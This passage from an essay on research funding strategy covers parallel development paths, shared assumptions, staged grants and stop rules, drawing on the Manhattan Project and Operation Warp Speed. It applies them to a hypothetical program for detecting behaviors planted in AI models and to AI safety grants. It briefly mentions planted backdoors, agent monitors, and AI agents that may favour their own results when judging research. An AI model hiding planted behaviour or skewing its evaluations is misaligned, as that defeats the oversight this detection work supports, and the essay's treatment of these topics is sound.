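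Richard Nelson worked through an example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) reports in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which works in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. Suppose the Air Force pays for n prototypes at once and finishes a good one if it has any. The chance that they are all poor is 0.6ⁿ, so

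expected cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ (millions of dollars)

expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ (months).

Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which gives the last column below.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
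| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an expected $12 million in later development, so building two is cheaper and faster than building one. A third saves only $7.2 million, so the Air Force pays a net $2.8 million to get the fighter 4.3 months sooner. That is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $650,000. A fourth is worthwhile only if each month is worth more than about $2.2 million.

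Scherer added the last row because Nelson had left out the option of trying designs in turn and stopping at the first good one. This option costs the least and takes the longest, and it is best if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer also found that trying designs in turn becomes more attractive if each team can learn from earlier failures, while trying them side by side becomes more attractive if the teams can learn from one another as they work.

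Unlike the fighter, the hypothetical program to detect planted behaviors has no $50 million development cost that a second attempt could reduce, because a detector that works on realistic test models is already most of the finished product. The reasons to fund several teams are therefore to save time and to guard against the risk that any one approach never works, a risk absent from Nelson's example.

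### When to stop adding teams, and when to drop some

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, adding one attempt to the first n raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)ⁿ. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that RAND's researchers concluded the benefit falls quickly beyond three or four attempts. That is true when each attempt has good odds. At 40 percent each, a fifth attempt adds about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent each, a fifth adds almost 7 points and a tenth still adds 4, so a manager should fund more attempts when each is unlikely to succeed.

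Dropping teams makes sense once the early work has shown which approaches are better. If the manager can rank the approaches no better after a year than at the start, cutting half of them is a guess. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* supports parallel work only if the early stages substantially reduce the uncertainty. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, likewise treat having better information when choosing an approach as one of the main benefits of parallel work.

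Scherer's later simulations suggest one reason to fund research in stages. He modeled trials that each had a 1 percent chance of success, as in the early search for a drug. Splitting them into two rounds, and running the second only if the first failed, was much more profitable than running them all at once. Adding a third and fourth round increased profits only a little.

### Ten projects and one assumption

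The formula above assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. Ten independent projects with a 10 percent chance each give

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

for at least one success. But projects often rest on a shared assumption, a belief on which several of them depend, so that they all fail if it is false. Suppose all ten rest on one assumption that is 50 percent likely to be true, and each succeeds 20 percent of the time when it holds. Each project still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now

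0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45 percent.

Now put five of the projects on a different assumption, also 50 percent likely and unrelated to the first. Each group of five has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34 percent chance of producing a success, and the chance that at least one group does is

1 − (1 − 0.34)² ≈ 56 percent.

Five groups of two, each relying on a different assumption, would have a 63 percent chance of success, almost as good as full independence. Doubling the number of teams on the single assumption from ten to twenty raises the chance only from 45 to 49 percent, and no number of teams can raise it above 50. Splitting the original ten into two groups with different assumptions gains more than twice as much at no extra cost. A manager should therefore spread teams across different assumptions rather than add more teams to the same one.

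The second assumption doesn't have to be as plausible as the first. If the first is 50 percent likely, moving five of the ten teams to the second improves the odds of success as long as the second is more than about 25 percent likely. Moving a single team helps if the second is more than about 12 percent likely, because the tenth team on the first assumption added only 1.3 percentage points to the chance of success. These thresholds assume that both approaches are equally likely to work if their assumptions hold, which may overstate the chances of strange ideas.

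Diversifying raises the chance of at least one success from 45 to 65 percent but lowers the chance of several. The expected number of successes is one in every arrangement. Ten projects that share an assumption produce two successes on average if it holds and none if it fails, while ten independent projects more often produce exactly one. A funder who values a second success as much as the first should be indifferent. In the detection program, a second detector would help if it caught behaviors the first missed, but most of the benefit would come from having one that works.

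Nobody can know that an assumption is 50 percent likely to be true. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes the manager ask which assumption would ruin the most projects if it were false.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the standard example of parallel research. It needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb design that would bring enough of the material together fast enough to explode. The two candidate materials were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, though in 1941 scientists knew of seven possible ways to do it. Plutonium had to be made in nuclear reactors, which nobody had built yet.

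The experts could not rank these routes. According to Scherer, the five leading methods changed places several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge looked like one of the best in December 1941, but the project canceled its production plant in November 1942. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, warned that dropping a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the scientists' estimate of the material needed for a bomb to be accurate to within something like 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten.

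Groves built two kinds of uranium plant and the plutonium reactors at the same time. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the early effort went into a "gun" design, which would fire one piece of material into another. A smaller group worked on a backup design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides.

By the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project's main approaches were in trouble. Neither uranium plant was enriching enough material. The first plutonium from a reactor had a spontaneous fission rate five times that of earlier samples, and the stray neutrons would make a plutonium gun fizzle instead of exploding. The project had a gun design that worked only with uranium, which it couldn't yet enrich in quantity, and it would soon have plenty of plutonium but no workable design for using it.

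The project's leaders recovered by turning to options they had ranked low. In two weeks Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, moved most of the laboratory onto implosion. He wound down the plutonium gun in a way that let the team restart it within a month if the measurements proved wrong. He also suggested reviving thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected, to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. The three uranium processes, which had been rivals, became steps in one production line. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium route. He criticizes earlier writers for treating parallel work as a contest in which the manager eventually picks one winner, when managers can also combine approaches, move people between them and add new ones.

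The case also illustrates the point about assumptions. The uranium and plutonium routes ran into trouble at about the same time but for unrelated reasons. The uranium problem was mostly industrial. The plutonium problem came from nuclear physics, so putting ten more teams on the plutonium gun would not have avoided it.

Few funders will ever be able to afford three factories when one might do, as the Manhattan Project did, but a funder with little money can still keep a few people on the second-best idea. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million and the electromagnetic plant $478 million, each roughly five times the $100 million that planners had expected in May 1942. The plutonium site at Hanford cost another $390 million. The backups that rescued the project cost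 far less. All the work at Los Alamos, including the early implosion group, cost $74 million, or 4 percent of the total, and the thermal diffusion plant cost less than $16 million, under 1 percent.

The same critic could say that people remember the Manhattan Project because it worked. Scherer's other examples have the same problem. Edison supposedly tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament, and DuPont made 81 compounds before it found nylon. Scherer acknowledges that nobody has systematic evidence on how widely organizations use parallel approaches, so nobody can say how often they fail. DARPA's Strategic Computing program also ran many lines of work at once, but they were parts that had to fit together, not alternatives.

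### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with a goal of 300 million doses, the first available by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, described the vaccine portfolio in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Officials planned to cover four platforms, or general methods of provoking an immune response, but ended up using three and backing two candidates on each. Two of the platforms were new to licensed vaccines. The protein platform already had a long record, including vaccines against hepatitis B and tetanus.

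GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) gives the position in January 2022:

| Platform | Candidates | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA (new) | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both available |
| Harmless carrier virus (new) | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Janssen available |
| Purified protein (proven) | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Neither available |

A cautious funder with money for one platform might well have chosen the proven one, and twenty months later would still have had no vaccine authorized in the United States. Vaccines on the same platform also tended to have similar results, with both messenger RNA vaccines arriving quickly and both protein vaccines arriving late. Six candidates are too few to prove much, but this pattern is what one would expect if platform mattered more than company.

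All six candidates taught the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. They relied on the assumption that immunity to the spike would protect people, and if it had not, all six would have failed, on all three platforms. The assumption was a good one, and the first two vaccines were about 95 percent effective in trials. But when the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021 with a heavily altered spike, protection against infection fell for all the vaccines at once, although protection against severe illness held up better. Officials had passed over an alternative that avoided the shared assumption, vaccines made from inactivated whole virus, which some Chinese companies were developing. According to PBS's *12 lessons COVID-19 taught us about developing vaccines during a pandemic*, they did so because such vaccines often provoke too weak a response,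 which is a sensible reason to accept the assumption.

By the end of September 2021, the government had committed at least $29.8 billion to the program. Of the 1.7 billion doses it had contracted for, 500 million were of vaccines that regulators had not authorized by late October. A critic could call those doses waste, but they were a form of insurance, and their cost was small compared with the economic damage of the pandemic. PBS counts five of the six projects as having led to vaccines in use, or soon to be in use, somewhere in the world.

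That defense depends on the size of the emergency. *Accelerating Vaccine Innovation for Emerging Infectious Diseases via Parallel Discovery* simulates a portfolio of 120 messenger RNA vaccine candidates against 11 emerging diseases. Investors lose an average of 6 percent a year, and the portfolio ends with a $9.5 billion loss. Clinical trials account for 94 percent of the spending. Spreading bets improves the chance of a success but doesn't make that success profitable, so a funder who values the public benefit has to pay.

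People remember examples selectively here too. COVID-19 turned out to be fairly easy to vaccinate against. Researchers have tried many platforms against HIV over several decades without producing a licensed vaccine, but hardly anyone cites that effort as a lesson in portfolio design.

### SWITCHES

Most programs can't spread their money as evenly as Warp Speed did. ARPA-E's SWITCHES program, which began funding projects in 2014, mostly backed one material. Its teams tried to replace silicon in the transistors that control large electric currents, such as those in electric cars and solar inverters. Silicon gets increasingly inefficient above 400 to 500 volts. The main target was a 1,200-volt, 100-amp device costing less than 10 cents per amp.

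ARPA-E funded 14 projects, of which eleven used gallium nitride, two used diamond and one used silicon carbide, according to the National Academies' *Case Studies Used to Assess ARPA-E's Operations*. If gallium nitride had proved impossible to make cheaply, the other three projects would have been left.

The eleven were less alike than this suggests. About half of the 14 projects were designing transistors, and the other half were developing better crystals to build them on. This work was complementary, since a good transistor design is of little use without an affordable crystal. The crystal teams also tried different methods. Some grew solid blocks, others peeled thin layers off a crystal, and one deposited a film on flexible metal tape. Counting projects by material therefore exaggerates how concentrated the program was, although counting teams would not show the concentration at all.

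The National Academies committee approved of the mix but found that hardly any large manufacturers of power electronics were taking part. Almost every project was therefore relying on one of them to adopt its result later. This risk did not depend on the material, so adding another diamond project would not have reduced it.

The committee wrote while most of the projects were still running, and it said it was too early to tell whether ARPA-E had chosen the right ideas. SWITCHES is evidence of how a director with discretion spreads money, and Goldstein and Kearney think the need for a varied portfolio may influence directors' choices across the agency. But we can learn little from SWITCHES about whether 11, 7 or 13 projects on gallium nitride would have been best.

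### Where safety research is concentrated

Counts of academic conference papers give a rough picture of how AI safety researchers spread their effort. The share of safety papers about interpretability and understanding models fell from about 56 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share on robustness, defenses, controlling what models can do and modeling threats rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent.

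The early figures are shaky because the field was small. Paper counts miss unpublished work at the labs and don't measure money. But the change is too large to be noise. As companies released chatbots, researchers turned to attacking them and building safeguards for them. Two broad groups now produce more than nine in ten papers.

Having two large groups instead of one doesn't help much if both rest on the same beliefs. Several beliefs are common to most of this work:

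| Shared assumption | Work that depends on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Future systems will be built much like today's language models | Most interpretability tools, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Developers adopt a new design, or models stop reasoning in readable text |
| The person checking a model can see inside it | Interpretability, and detectors that read a model's weights | Suppliers give customers and regulators only the model's answers |
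| Doctored models resemble models that go wrong on their own | Most tests of methods for finding hidden behavior | Natural faults leave different traces, or none |
| There is enough time left | Theory, and training new researchers | Very powerful systems arrive within a few years |

With agent foundations nearly gone, the field is in effect betting against that last assumption, or at least betting that tools for present-day systems will carry over to later ones. That may well be right. But so few researchers still work on the theory that adding a few more would change the field's portfolio more than adding another hundred to safeguards. Whether that would also improve the field's chances of success depends on whether theory has any real prospect of working in time.

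AI Forge's equal split among interpretability, control and robustness is a sensible way to cover topics, but a funder could follow it exactly and still support only projects that need access to a model's internals.

The manager of the hypothetical detection program could write down what would make each proposal fail, then group the proposals by that reason. A team that questions a model to find its trigger fails if the trigger is too long or strange to guess. A team that reads the model's internal activity fails if the planted behavior leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Comparing the model with an earlier copy fails if someone has tampered with that copy too, and slightly disturbing the weights to look for odd behavior fails if the planted behavior is too robust to be exposed this way. If most of the good proposals would fail for the same reason, the manager should look for a team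 whose approach would fail for a different one, even if that team is somewhat weaker.

Even then, every team would be assuming that the program's own test models are realistic. If they aren't, all of the teams are working on the wrong problem. Having two groups plant behaviors independently, by different methods, would reduce this risk more than adding another detection team.

### The case for concentrating

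People who run safety programs have good reasons to resist spreading money across many approaches. A research team below a certain size spends much of its time on administration and recruiting. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. If powerful systems are only a few years away, a program that pursues many ideas might finish none of them in time.

The best team size depends partly on how size affects a team's chance of success. Suppose the same money pays for either ten teams with a 10 percent chance each or twenty teams half as big. The twenty are more likely to produce at least one success only if each has more than a 5.1 percent chance. If halving a team cuts its chance to 3 percent, the chance of at least one success drops from 65 to 46 percent, which is about as bad as putting all ten teams on one assumption. Five teams of double size do better than ten if each has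 more than a 19 percent chance. Such an increase is plausible where experiments are expensive, but much less so for theory, where two people may do as well as ten.

But a program with few teams can still vary the assumptions they rely on. If five large teams each have a 19 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent when they rely on five separate assumptions, but only 45 percent when they all rely on one assumption that is 50 percent likely to be true. The program can also make smaller teams viable by buying computing power and test models once for all teams.

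A short deadline rules out approaches that need a decade, which is a fair reason to drop some theory. But it strengthens the case for working on the remaining approaches in parallel, because there is no time to try them in turn. Groves pursued several approaches at once because he was in a hurry. Lenfle thinks that with more time the Manhattan Project would probably have done more basic research before building anything.

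A small funder has a better argument for concentrating, which is that others are funding the rest of the field. In the earlier example, suppose others already support ten teams on one assumption, for a 45 percent chance of success. Adding five teams on that assumption would raise the chance to 48 percent, while adding them on a separate, equally likely assumption would raise it to 63 percent. So a funder with enough money for five teams can reasonably put all of them on one neglected assumption, provided it knows what others are funding. Safety funders could make this much easier by telling each other which assumptions their grants depend on, as well as which topics they cover.

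### Cheap attempts by AI agents

AI agents, language models that can write code and run experiments with little supervision, make it far cheaper to try something small. A manager who could once afford ten attempts at an idea can now afford hundreds. Scherer has a useful way to think about what happens when the price falls. He compares choosing research projects to throwing darts blindly at a board with 100 cells, each containing a prize. Most prizes are small and a few are huge, with an average of $7,032, and hitting the same cell twice pays nothing extra. After n throws, a given cell has a 0.99ⁿ chance of being untouched, so the next throw is worth on average

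7,032 × 0.99ⁿ dollars.

The best number of throws is about 56 if each costs $4,000, about 125 at $2,000, and over 260 at $500. The results of Scherer's own simulation are noisier because a few enormous prizes dominate them. When attempts get cheap, a manager should make many more of them and tolerate a lot of duplication.

This works only if the darts land all over the board. Scherer warns that they may not if one organization throws them all and favors certain technical approaches. If every dart lands in the same quarter of the board, the organization can win at most 25 prizes, however many darts it throws.

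AI agents may well have this problem. Agents that run on one model share the same training, so a thousand of them might all start from the same familiar idea, which would make them closer to one project than to a thousand. In the arithmetic above, if that idea depends on an assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true, the agents could bring the chance of success very close to 50 percent but no higher.

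The detection program could use agents for work where such sameness would do little harm. Once a person has proposed a new way to find planted behaviors, agents can try dozens of versions of it on small models within days. This makes the early stage of research cheap, which was one of Nelson's conditions for running approaches in parallel. It also gives a manager quick evidence about which approaches to drop.

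Getting varied approaches from the agents takes more deliberate effort. The manager can assign each group of agents a different assumption and forbid it to use the others. Using models from different developers may help a little, although they have learned from much of the same published research. The manager should count the assumptions the agents tested, because they will run many experiments even if they test few assumptions.

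People also have to review the results, because agents may favor their own work and shouldn't choose the winners. Reviewers will have to examine the most promising attempts and some of the rejected ones. With hundreds of attempts, the program may run short of good reviewers long before it runs short of money for agents. A manager who used to spend most of the budget on people doing experiments might do better to hire a few people who are good at thinking of untried approaches and noticing when a strange result matters.

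## Releasing money in stages

A manager who has picked a varied set of projects doesn't have to fund them all in full at the start. Under staged funding, each team gets a small first amount, and the manager releases more only after checking the results. The first stage helps the manager decide whether the rest of the project is worth funding. It is worthwhile if it costs far less than the whole project and if some possible result would make the manager stop, since otherwise the check only delays the work.

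### Testing the likeliest cheap failure first

The manager learns little from the first stage if the team does the safe work first and leaves the uncertain part for later. Teams often do this because steady progress is pleasant and looks good in a report. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued against this in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018).

Suppose a team in the hypothetical detection program wants to find planted behaviors by reading a model's weights. It needs software that can run its method on a very large model, which will take six months and has a 90 percent chance of working. It also needs planted behaviors to leave some trace in the weights. The team can test this on a small model in two months, and there is a 40 percent chance that the trace is there. The idea is dead if either step fails. If the team builds the software first, it expects to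 spend

6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 months,

because it goes on to the trace test only if the software works. If it looks for the trace first, it expects to spend

2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 months.

The chance that both steps work is 36 percent in either order, so looking for the trace first doesn't lower the team's chance of success. Over three years, a team that always looked for the trace first could get through about eight ideas like this one, compared with four or five for a team that always built the software first.

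The general rule follows from the same sum. If steps A and B take times t_A and t_B and have chances p_A and p_B of working, A should come first when

(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B.

Each side is a step's chance of failure divided by the months of work it takes. The trace test scores 0.6/2 = 0.30 and the software scores 0.1/6 ≈ 0.017. With more than two steps, the team sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. Steinhardt uses closely related measures, such as the time a step is expected to save. The rule also works with dollars in place of months.

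Doing the quickest step first is a different rule and often a bad one. A one-month step that is 99 percent certain to succeed scores only 0.01, so it should come after even the six-month software step.

Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before he started working this way, and that he finished a project about every four months afterward, though he adds that other changes helped. This is one person's experience, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. Although the probabilities are guesses, one score in the example is 18 times the other, so the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the order.

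A bigger worry is that the quick test may give the wrong answer. A small model might hide a planted behavior in a way that a large one would not, or the team may have searched poorly for the trace. Steinhardt warns researchers against confusing an approach with one version of it. Before dropping the idea, the team should ask whether its result counts against every way of reading the weights or only the one it tried.

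The manager can build the rule into the call for proposals by asking each applicant to list the project's steps, with an estimated time and chance of success for each. The first payment then covers the steps that score highest under the rule. Some applicants will skew their estimates of success, but even a skewed list makes it harder to spend the first payment on a polished demonstration of something nobody doubted.

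### What an early check adds to a $30 million budget

Suppose each project in the hypothetical program costs $6 million to complete and has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The budget then pays for five projects, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

Alternatively, the manager could start ten projects at $1 million each, check them, and continue up to four at $5 million each. The most this can cost is also $30 million. Suppose the check passes 80 percent of the projects that would eventually succeed, and that projects bound to fail never take a place from one of these. Each project then has an 8 percent chance of passing and succeeding, so the chance of at least one success is

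1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57 percent.

Real checks also pass some projects that are bound to fail, and these can take a good project's place when there are only four. The table below shows how much this matters if the manager picks at random whenever too many projects pass. The last column is for a manager who starts fifteen projects at $1 million and continues up to three.

| Share of doomed projects that pass | Five projects at $6 million | Ten starts, up to four continued | Fifteen starts, up to three continued |
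|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 57% | 71% |
| 20 percent | 41% | 56% | 62% |
| 50 percent | 41% | 46% | 39% |
| 80 percent | 41% | 34% | 27% |

In the bottom row, the check passes good and doomed projects equally often, so it gives the manager no information. Funding five projects in full without a check would have been better, because the money spent on starting the extra teams is wasted. With ten starts, staging no longer beats five full grants once the check passes more than about 60 percent of the doomed projects. Even if the check stopped every doomed project, it would also have to pass more than half of the good ones for staging to do better.

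The number of starts should therefore depend on how good the check is. Fifteen starts is clearly better than ten if the check lets through only one in five doomed projects, but clearly worse if it lets through half of them. A manager who doesn't know how good the check is can start ten projects and work on improving it.

Staging can also leave money unspent. If 20 percent of doomed projects pass, the manager continues two or three projects on average and spends about $22 million of the $30 million. The rest could pay for new projects or for the test models. The calculations leave out the cost of the test models, which would lower every figure in the table somewhat. They also treat the projects as independent, although projects that rest on a shared assumption are not.

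### Small first grants and large second ones

For decades, the Energy Department has given small companies research money in two stages, under the same federal program that the Air Force uses. A Phase 1 grant pays a firm about $150,000 to show that its idea works. Phase 1 winners can then compete for a Phase 2 grant of around $1 million.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell measured the effect of both stages. Her data cover more than 5,000 applicants between 1983 and 2013, according to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*. Department officials ranked the firms in each competition and followed the rankings when making awards, so Howell could use a regression discontinuity design.

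Phase 1 grants roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent in Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. They also raised patenting, revenue and the firm's chance of survival. Phase 2 grants, though several times larger, had no measurable effect except a small gain in patents weighted by citations, according to Howell's NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

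Howell concludes that firms used their Phase 1 grants to build prototypes, and she thinks it unlikely that investors were simply backing whichever firms the department had picked. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money, which suggests that the cash mattered. Santoleri et al. tested this more directly with a European program that gave some firms a mark of quality but no grant, and those firms did no better than others. A Phase 1 grant therefore seems to pay for evidence that the idea works, as a first stage should, and in this case investors used that evidence.

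Howell's weak result for Phase 2 applies only to the firms that sought a second grant, so it doesn't prove that later money is useless. Almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and these were disproportionately firms that had already found private investors. The remaining applicants were mostly firms that investors had passed over, so the estimate doesn't measure what a large grant would have done for the others.

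For a program with two stages, the findings support a first payment just big enough to produce a result that an outsider can judge. Any money beyond that would do more good funding another project's first stage, since one Phase 2 grant costs as much as six or seven Phase 1 grants. The second payment shouldn't be automatic and should go to good projects that nobody else will fund.

In AI safety, that last group probably includes most of the good projects. Venture investors took over funding the strongest energy firms, but a team with a promising detector for planted behaviors has no obvious investor. If the hypothetical program copied the energy results literally and spent everything on first grants, it might end up with several convincing prototypes but no finished detector. The program should keep the $20 million for continuing projects.

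Strong AI safety researchers get offers from the labs, and a team with a good early result will get more of them. If the program manager takes four months to decide on the next payment, the best people may have left by then, while the weaker teams will still be waiting. Deciding within a few weeks of the progress check would reduce this risk, as would bridge funding for salaries.

### The case for patience

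Everything so far assumes that projects are equally promising whether or not the funder checks on them. But researchers who know that a check is coming may choose different projects.

Imagine a researcher with two years of work ahead. A familiar method produces a result in half of all years. A new method has a 35 percent chance of working, and if it works it produces a result every year. A researcher who tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, expects

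0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03 results,

against 1 from using the familiar method throughout. Exploring is slightly better. Now suppose the funder ends the grant after any year without a result. The familiar method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 results on average, and the new one yields 0.35 × 2 = 0.70. A sensible researcher will stay with the familiar method. The funder meant to save money on failures and has instead discouraged the attempts it wanted.

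The economist Gustavo Manso developed this argument formally in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, the best way to encourage someone to explore is to tolerate early failure, and sometimes even reward it, while paying well for long-run success. Manso also finds that the person needs timely feedback, which helps a researcher see that a new method isn't working and change course. A funder can therefore usefully review results every few months, but tying funding to each review does harm.

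In the hypothetical program, this effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. If the prospect of a check led applicants to propose safer and duller projects, each with a 6.4 percent chance of leading to a working detector instead of 10 percent, ten starts with a good check would do no better than five full grants to the bolder applicants.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares Howard Hughes investigators with NIH grantees, is the best-known evidence for patient funding. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists to five-year terms, tended to be forgiving at the first renewal, and gave some temporary funding to scientists whose appointments ended. The NIH grants in the comparison had short review cycles and renewal rules that penalized failure.

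The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and his co-authors compared changes in their output with changes among NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes appointees. The appointments raised total publications by 39 percent and publications in the top 1 percent by citations by 96 percent. Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Both increases are what one would expect from people taking bigger risks. Their papers also moved toward topics that were new to them.

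The study has a serious weakness because the institute chose these scientists expecting them to do well. Matching on past records can't account for strengths the selectors saw that the records didn't show. Hughes investigators also received more money and a prestigious title, and either could raise citations even if the funder's patience had no effect. I would still give the study real weight because these alternatives don't easily explain the flops.

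Evidence from labs' own decisions supports the same conclusion. *Exploit or Explore?* models how scientific labs divide resources among projects and finds that the labs explored, accepting some immediate loss to learn which projects were promising. In its simulations, labs that did not explore had substantially lower output and citations. However, the labs ran these checks themselves, and presumably nobody lost a job over a negative result.

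The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was patient but still funded these scientists in stages, reviewing them after five years and dropping some. Its program differs from the hypothetical one mostly in having a longer first stage and in judging a person over several projects. The hypothetical program judges one project early, at the $1 million check.

### Which safety work needs which treatment

Short stages suit work in which an early result predicts the final one. Methods for finding behaviors planted in a model qualify, because a team can try one on small models within months and the manager can score the result. Monitors for AI agents and attacks on a model's safeguards also qualify. A monitor that misses most of the bad actions in a simple test is unlikely to catch them in a hard one, so the manager will seldom lose a good monitor by dropping it after the simple test. For this work, the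 manager should fund many small projects and continue the best.

Staged funding suits alignment theory poorly. After six months, a theorist on the way to an important result and one who is getting nowhere may both have only three abandoned definitions to show. If a check can't tell them apart, staging does worse than full grants. Theorists can also easily retreat to safer problems, such as small extensions of published theorems, and Manso's argument predicts that they would do so under staged funding. Theorists need long grants from a funder who judges them rather than their interim results and expects some of them to fail.

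AI has made one useful check on theory much easier, though. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in an interview that Reed (2026) recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast that theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. A theorist can now have agents try to refute a conjecture before spending a year building on it, which applies the ordering rule to mathematics. Theorists should run this check for themselves, because if the funder asked for the results every quarter, they would choose conjectures that were likely to survive.

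Some work shouldn't be funded in stages because the rest of the program depends on it. In the detection program, every team needs the test models, so paying for them in installments would mostly delay the teams. The builders should still start with the doubtful part by checking, on a handful of models, whether the planted behaviors are realistic enough to be worth detecting. The malware analysts and chip engineers who spend a few months learning about language models should also get their money without conditions, since there is nothing to check yet.

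A long grant is a bigger commitment when time is short. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive in two to three years, although he allows that it might take ten or twenty. A five-year grant made today runs until late 2031. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, which introduces a group studying the foundations of agency, says such work probably won't be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Funding it is therefore a bet on slower progress, which is reasonable for part of a budget as long as the funder knows it is making that bet.

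### The Resolution grant

The largest current two-part grant went to that group's parent organization, Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. The founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI heavily in their own research. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs."

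Those conditions measure growth. They keep Coefficient Giving from paying for staff who never arrive and computing that nobody needs, which is good budgeting, but Resolution could meet both even if all its research failed. Compute needs are an especially poor sign of progress, because a system of AI researchers that keeps making mistakes may well use more computing than one that works. Hiring is a slightly better sign, because experienced theorists with other offers will look hard at the work before they join. However, Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, so they may join as much for the salary as for the research.

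Future donors may later test Resolution's results. Resolution says in its announcement that it will seek larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success. In its launch post, it planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research at once. On that plan, the whole $160 million is the first stage of an effort that would cost over a billion dollars. Neither post defines success clearly enough for those donors to agree on whether Resolution has achieved it.

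Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety, made under a policy to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction, and doesn't mention the conditions. The funder often begins smaller. It started an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety with what it calls an initial grant of $10 million. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its first grant to what became MATS, now an important training program for safety researchers, was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was some students' side project. In global health, its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers new funds $200,000 to $10 million at the earliest stage, with a separate track of $10 million to over $50 million for scaling up.

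There is a good case for treating Resolution differently. Much of its work is theory, where short stages work badly, and Coefficient Giving is backing people with long records, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, left a tenured position in mathematics to work on alignment, and few people would do that for a short trial grant. Repeated reviews would also take up staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is its main constraint, and judging alignment theory takes staff who understand it.

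Even so, one part of the plan could have been tested early. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, but says it isn't confident automation will work in time. The ordering rule puts this test first, because automation may well fail and testing it would cost little compared with a staff of 80. Researchers could give the system problems with known answers, along with some plausible but wrong proofs, and count how many mistakes it catches. The result would help considerably in deciding whether to spend the next $52 million on more computing or more theorists.

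A funder can also set conditions on results without punishing failure. Irving told Reed that showing an approach to alignment runs into a fundamental obstacle would be valuable, because it could justify slowing down or moving effort elsewhere. A funder could release the conditional money if outside theorists agree that Resolution has either made one of its approaches work or ruled one out, even the team's favorite.

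## Setting stop rules and using them

Staged funding saves money only if the manager withholds the later payments. This is hard to do to people the manager chose and has worked with for months. It is easier if the manager and the team agreed before the work began on what would end it, which is called a stop rule or kill criterion. A missed milestone usually starts a discussion about what went wrong, while a stop rule ends the funding on a set date unless someone gives a good reason to continue.

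### What a stop rule contains

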